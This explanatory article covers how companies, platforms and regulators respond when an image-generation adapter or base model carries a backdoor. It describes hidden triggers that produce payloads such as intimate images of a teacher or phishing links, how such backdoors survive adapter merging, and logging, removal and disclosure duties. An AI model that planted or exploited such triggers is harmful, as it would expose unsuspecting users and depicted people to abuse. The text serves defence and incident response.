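When everyone wants the file gone, the company can easily forget to preserve the evidence. It should keep a locked copy of the adapter and its hash, and record the base model version, the settings, the filters in use and the uploader's details. The hosting platform should do the same before it removes the public copy. Red Hat demonstrated that on a badly configured language-model server, someone could load an adapter, use it and unload it again without leaving a file behind. An image service that lets customers choose adapters should therefore log every one it loads.

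Next, the company decides what to keep disabled. It can easily block a trigger that is a meaningless string, but blocking "tulips" would be impractical in a tool used by garden shops, so it would have to remove the adapter instead. If the base model is at fault, the safest quick response is to return to an earlier version that doesn't produce the payload. A deployer that gets its pictures through another company's online service may not have that option. Cesarano and Monperrus note that such providers can replace a model without notice and stop offering the old one. The deployer would then have to switch supplier or suspend the feature.

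### The following weeks

The company next has to find out who else received the payload. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend labelling every output with the versions of the model, filters and other components that produced it, which they say common systems don't yet do. These records needn't take much storage. At one kilobyte per request, a service with 10 million requests a day would add about 10 gigabytes daily. If a record also includes the prompt, the settings and the number that fixes the starting noise, engineers can usually recreate a suspicious picture without storing the original.

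Privacy is a better reason to limit these records, because prompts can reveal a lot about people. A company could delete customers' names early and keep the technical details longer. It would then know how many people an attack had reached, but might no longer be able to contact them.

Tracing the source requires information from several parties. The deployer knows which adapter it used, the platform knows which account uploaded it, and perhaps only the adapter's author knows where the training pictures came from. If the author blames a free picture collection, as in the shop's case, investigators should look for the payload in that collection and warn its publisher. The developer of the base model should check its own data and access records only if the payload also appears without the adapter.

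The usual repair for a poisoned adapter is to replace it. A base model is harder to replace, and removing one known trigger can leave another in place. The developer should retrain from an earlier clean version if it can afford to, and publish a new hash so that customers can tell the repaired file from the old one.

The platform and the deployer should start warning people before the repair is finished. The platform is best placed to contact people who downloaded the adapter, and the deployer can contact customers who used it. Each warning should give the file's name and hash, describe the payload and explain what to do. A shop couldn't tell from a general notice about improved safety systems whether to take down posters it made with the generator last month.

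Someone also has to tell the teacher. The deployer probably doesn't know who she is, so the shop may have to do it, with the deployer's help. She needs to know where the picture appeared and for how long, and to have a written statement that software generated it. StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, can create a hash of an intimate picture on her own device, so the picture never leaves it. Participating platforms use the hash to find copies.

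### Which deadlines apply?

The US Take It Down Act gives the teacher her clearest right to quick removal. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate picture and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026, a Federal Trade Commission press release). This applies even though software made the picture and the shop posted it by accident. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

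The duty covers many services where users share content, including social media, messaging and image-sharing sites (Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*). The design tool might be covered only if it has a public gallery. A site like Civitai would have to remove an explicit preview picture of the teacher, but not the adapter that produced it, because the 48-hour rule applies to pictures and videos. The FTC suggests giving each request a number so that people can track it, and tells victims where to complain if a platform does nothing (*Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026).

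The other deadlines depend on the kind of company and the kind of harm.

| Rule | Who must act | What starts it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | Platforms with user-posted content | A valid request about an intimate picture | 48 hours |
| Federal law on child abuse material (US) | Online services | Learning of apparent child abuse material | Report as soon as reasonably possible |
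| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the very largest models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Developers of systemic-risk models | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software products | Learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness | First warning in 24 hours, more detail in 72 |
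| Digital Services Act (EU) | Hosting platforms | A report of illegal content | Promptly, with no fixed number of hours |

Developers of systemic-risk models can also sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which defines "undue delay" in days. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, also lists serious harm to health and violations of fundamental rights as reasons to report, for which the code allows 15 days. If an employee planted a backdoor in such a model, that might well be a reportable breach, even if no customer had typed the trigger.

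The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began in September 2026. They could apply to a drawing program that customers install on their computers, but the Act usually does not cover purely online services. It is unclear whether regulators would treat behaviour hidden in a model's weights as a "vulnerability".

In the shop's case, only the 48-hour removal duty clearly applies. If the design-tool company stopped the pictures, it could keep the incident private without missing any of these deadlines. It should still report the incident to a public record such as the AI Incident Database. No such record contains a confirmed case, so even one careful account would help other companies recognise the next one.

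### LAION-5B

The best precedent for bad data that has already spread into other models is LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion captioned pictures on the web, though no attacker was involved. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child abuse material in the dataset. Developers had already trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on it. LAION, the German non-profit that published the list, withdrew it at once.

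LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. Anyone with the old version could compare it with the new one and delete the same entries. The work took more than eight months, even though LAION had expert help and specialists had already catalogued the illegal pictures. Slanted or mislabelled pictures would be much harder to identify, because no such catalogue exists for them.

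Cleaning the list did not change models already trained on it. Stanford's researchers recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safety measures. As Cesarano and Monperrus explain, however, no software linked the dataset to the models that descended from it, so nobody could produce a complete list of models to withdraw. The company Runway took down its official copy of version 1.5 in August 2024, but other people kept sharing their copies, and several of the 2026 backdoor studies still used that version.

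LAION's quick withdrawal was still right because it stopped new developers from downloading the material. A publisher that discovers poison should do the same without waiting for a perfect replacement. It should also keep a private record of exactly what it removed so that developers can find out whether their own copies contain it.

### Files that nobody can recall

A platform that deletes an adapter from its site can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. It can contact people who downloaded the file while logged in, but some will have closed their accounts or passed the file to friends, and others will ignore the message.

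Merging makes a poisoned adapter harder to find. It produces a new file with a different name and hash, so a platform that searches for exact copies of the adapter will miss it. The uploader may not remember everything that went into the merged file. Chen and colleagues found that the payload can survive several rounds of merging.

A platform that keeps the poisoned file might be able to find some of the adapters later made from it by comparing weights. If each merge halved the poisoned adapter's contribution, one thirty-second would be left after five merges. If all the adapters were about equally strong and otherwise unrelated, the correlation between the poisoned adapter's changes and the mixture's would still be about 0.05, whereas for unrelated adapters with millions of weights it would normally be below 0.001. Real adapters for the same base model may resemble one another for reasons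 unrelated to the poisoning, so the platform would have to test the matches before removing anything. The method also needs a poisoned file to compare with, which is another reason to keep a locked copy.

Even a perfect search would cover only one platform. Other platforms would have to search too, so the first should offer them the poisoned file under an agreement that restricts its use. The only remedy for copies on home computers is a warning clear enough that people delete the file themselves.

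### Should a company publish the trigger?

Disclosure of a poisoned adapter doesn't need to be delayed, because a platform can remove the file the same day. Security researchers who find a flaw in software often tell its maker privately and wait, commonly for up to 90 days, before publishing the details, so that the maker can repair the flaw before other people learn to exploit it. With a poisoned adapter, the attacker already knows the trigger, and people who downloaded the file keep using it until the platform warns them.

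Deciding when to disclose the problem publicly is harder if the poisoned model is a base model used in hundreds of products. A few days' private warning would let the companies that rely on it switch to another version before the news spreads. Waiting ninety days would be hard to justify if ordinary users were receiving obscene pictures in the meantime.

The company should announce the file's name, hash and payload early, but whether it should include the trigger depends on what others could do with it. If the word "tulips" produces a phishing link, publishing the word lets users avoid it and check old pictures, and strangers gain little from knowing it. But if a secret key produces sexual images, anyone who reads it could use it on every remaining copy of the file. The company should share that key in confidence with other platforms and image services so that they can block it and search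 their logs.

It could also publish a hash of the key. Other services could then hash strings from their users' prompts and check for a match without learning the key in advance. This keeps the key secret only if it is long and random, because anyone could find an ordinary word by hashing a dictionary.

Chen and colleagues left the most effective settings out of their paper, and they offer the code only to verified researchers and platform security teams. Other scientists can request the code to check the work, but this may be harder for an independent critic without a university address. The AI Act doesn't prevent this research, because it exempts models developed and used solely for scientific purposes.

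If a company withholds the trigger, customers can't check for themselves whether it is telling the truth about the sabotage. An outside laboratory could test a secured copy of the poisoned model and publish its findings without revealing the trigger. It may never be safe to release the trigger, because people can keep copies of the model indefinitely.
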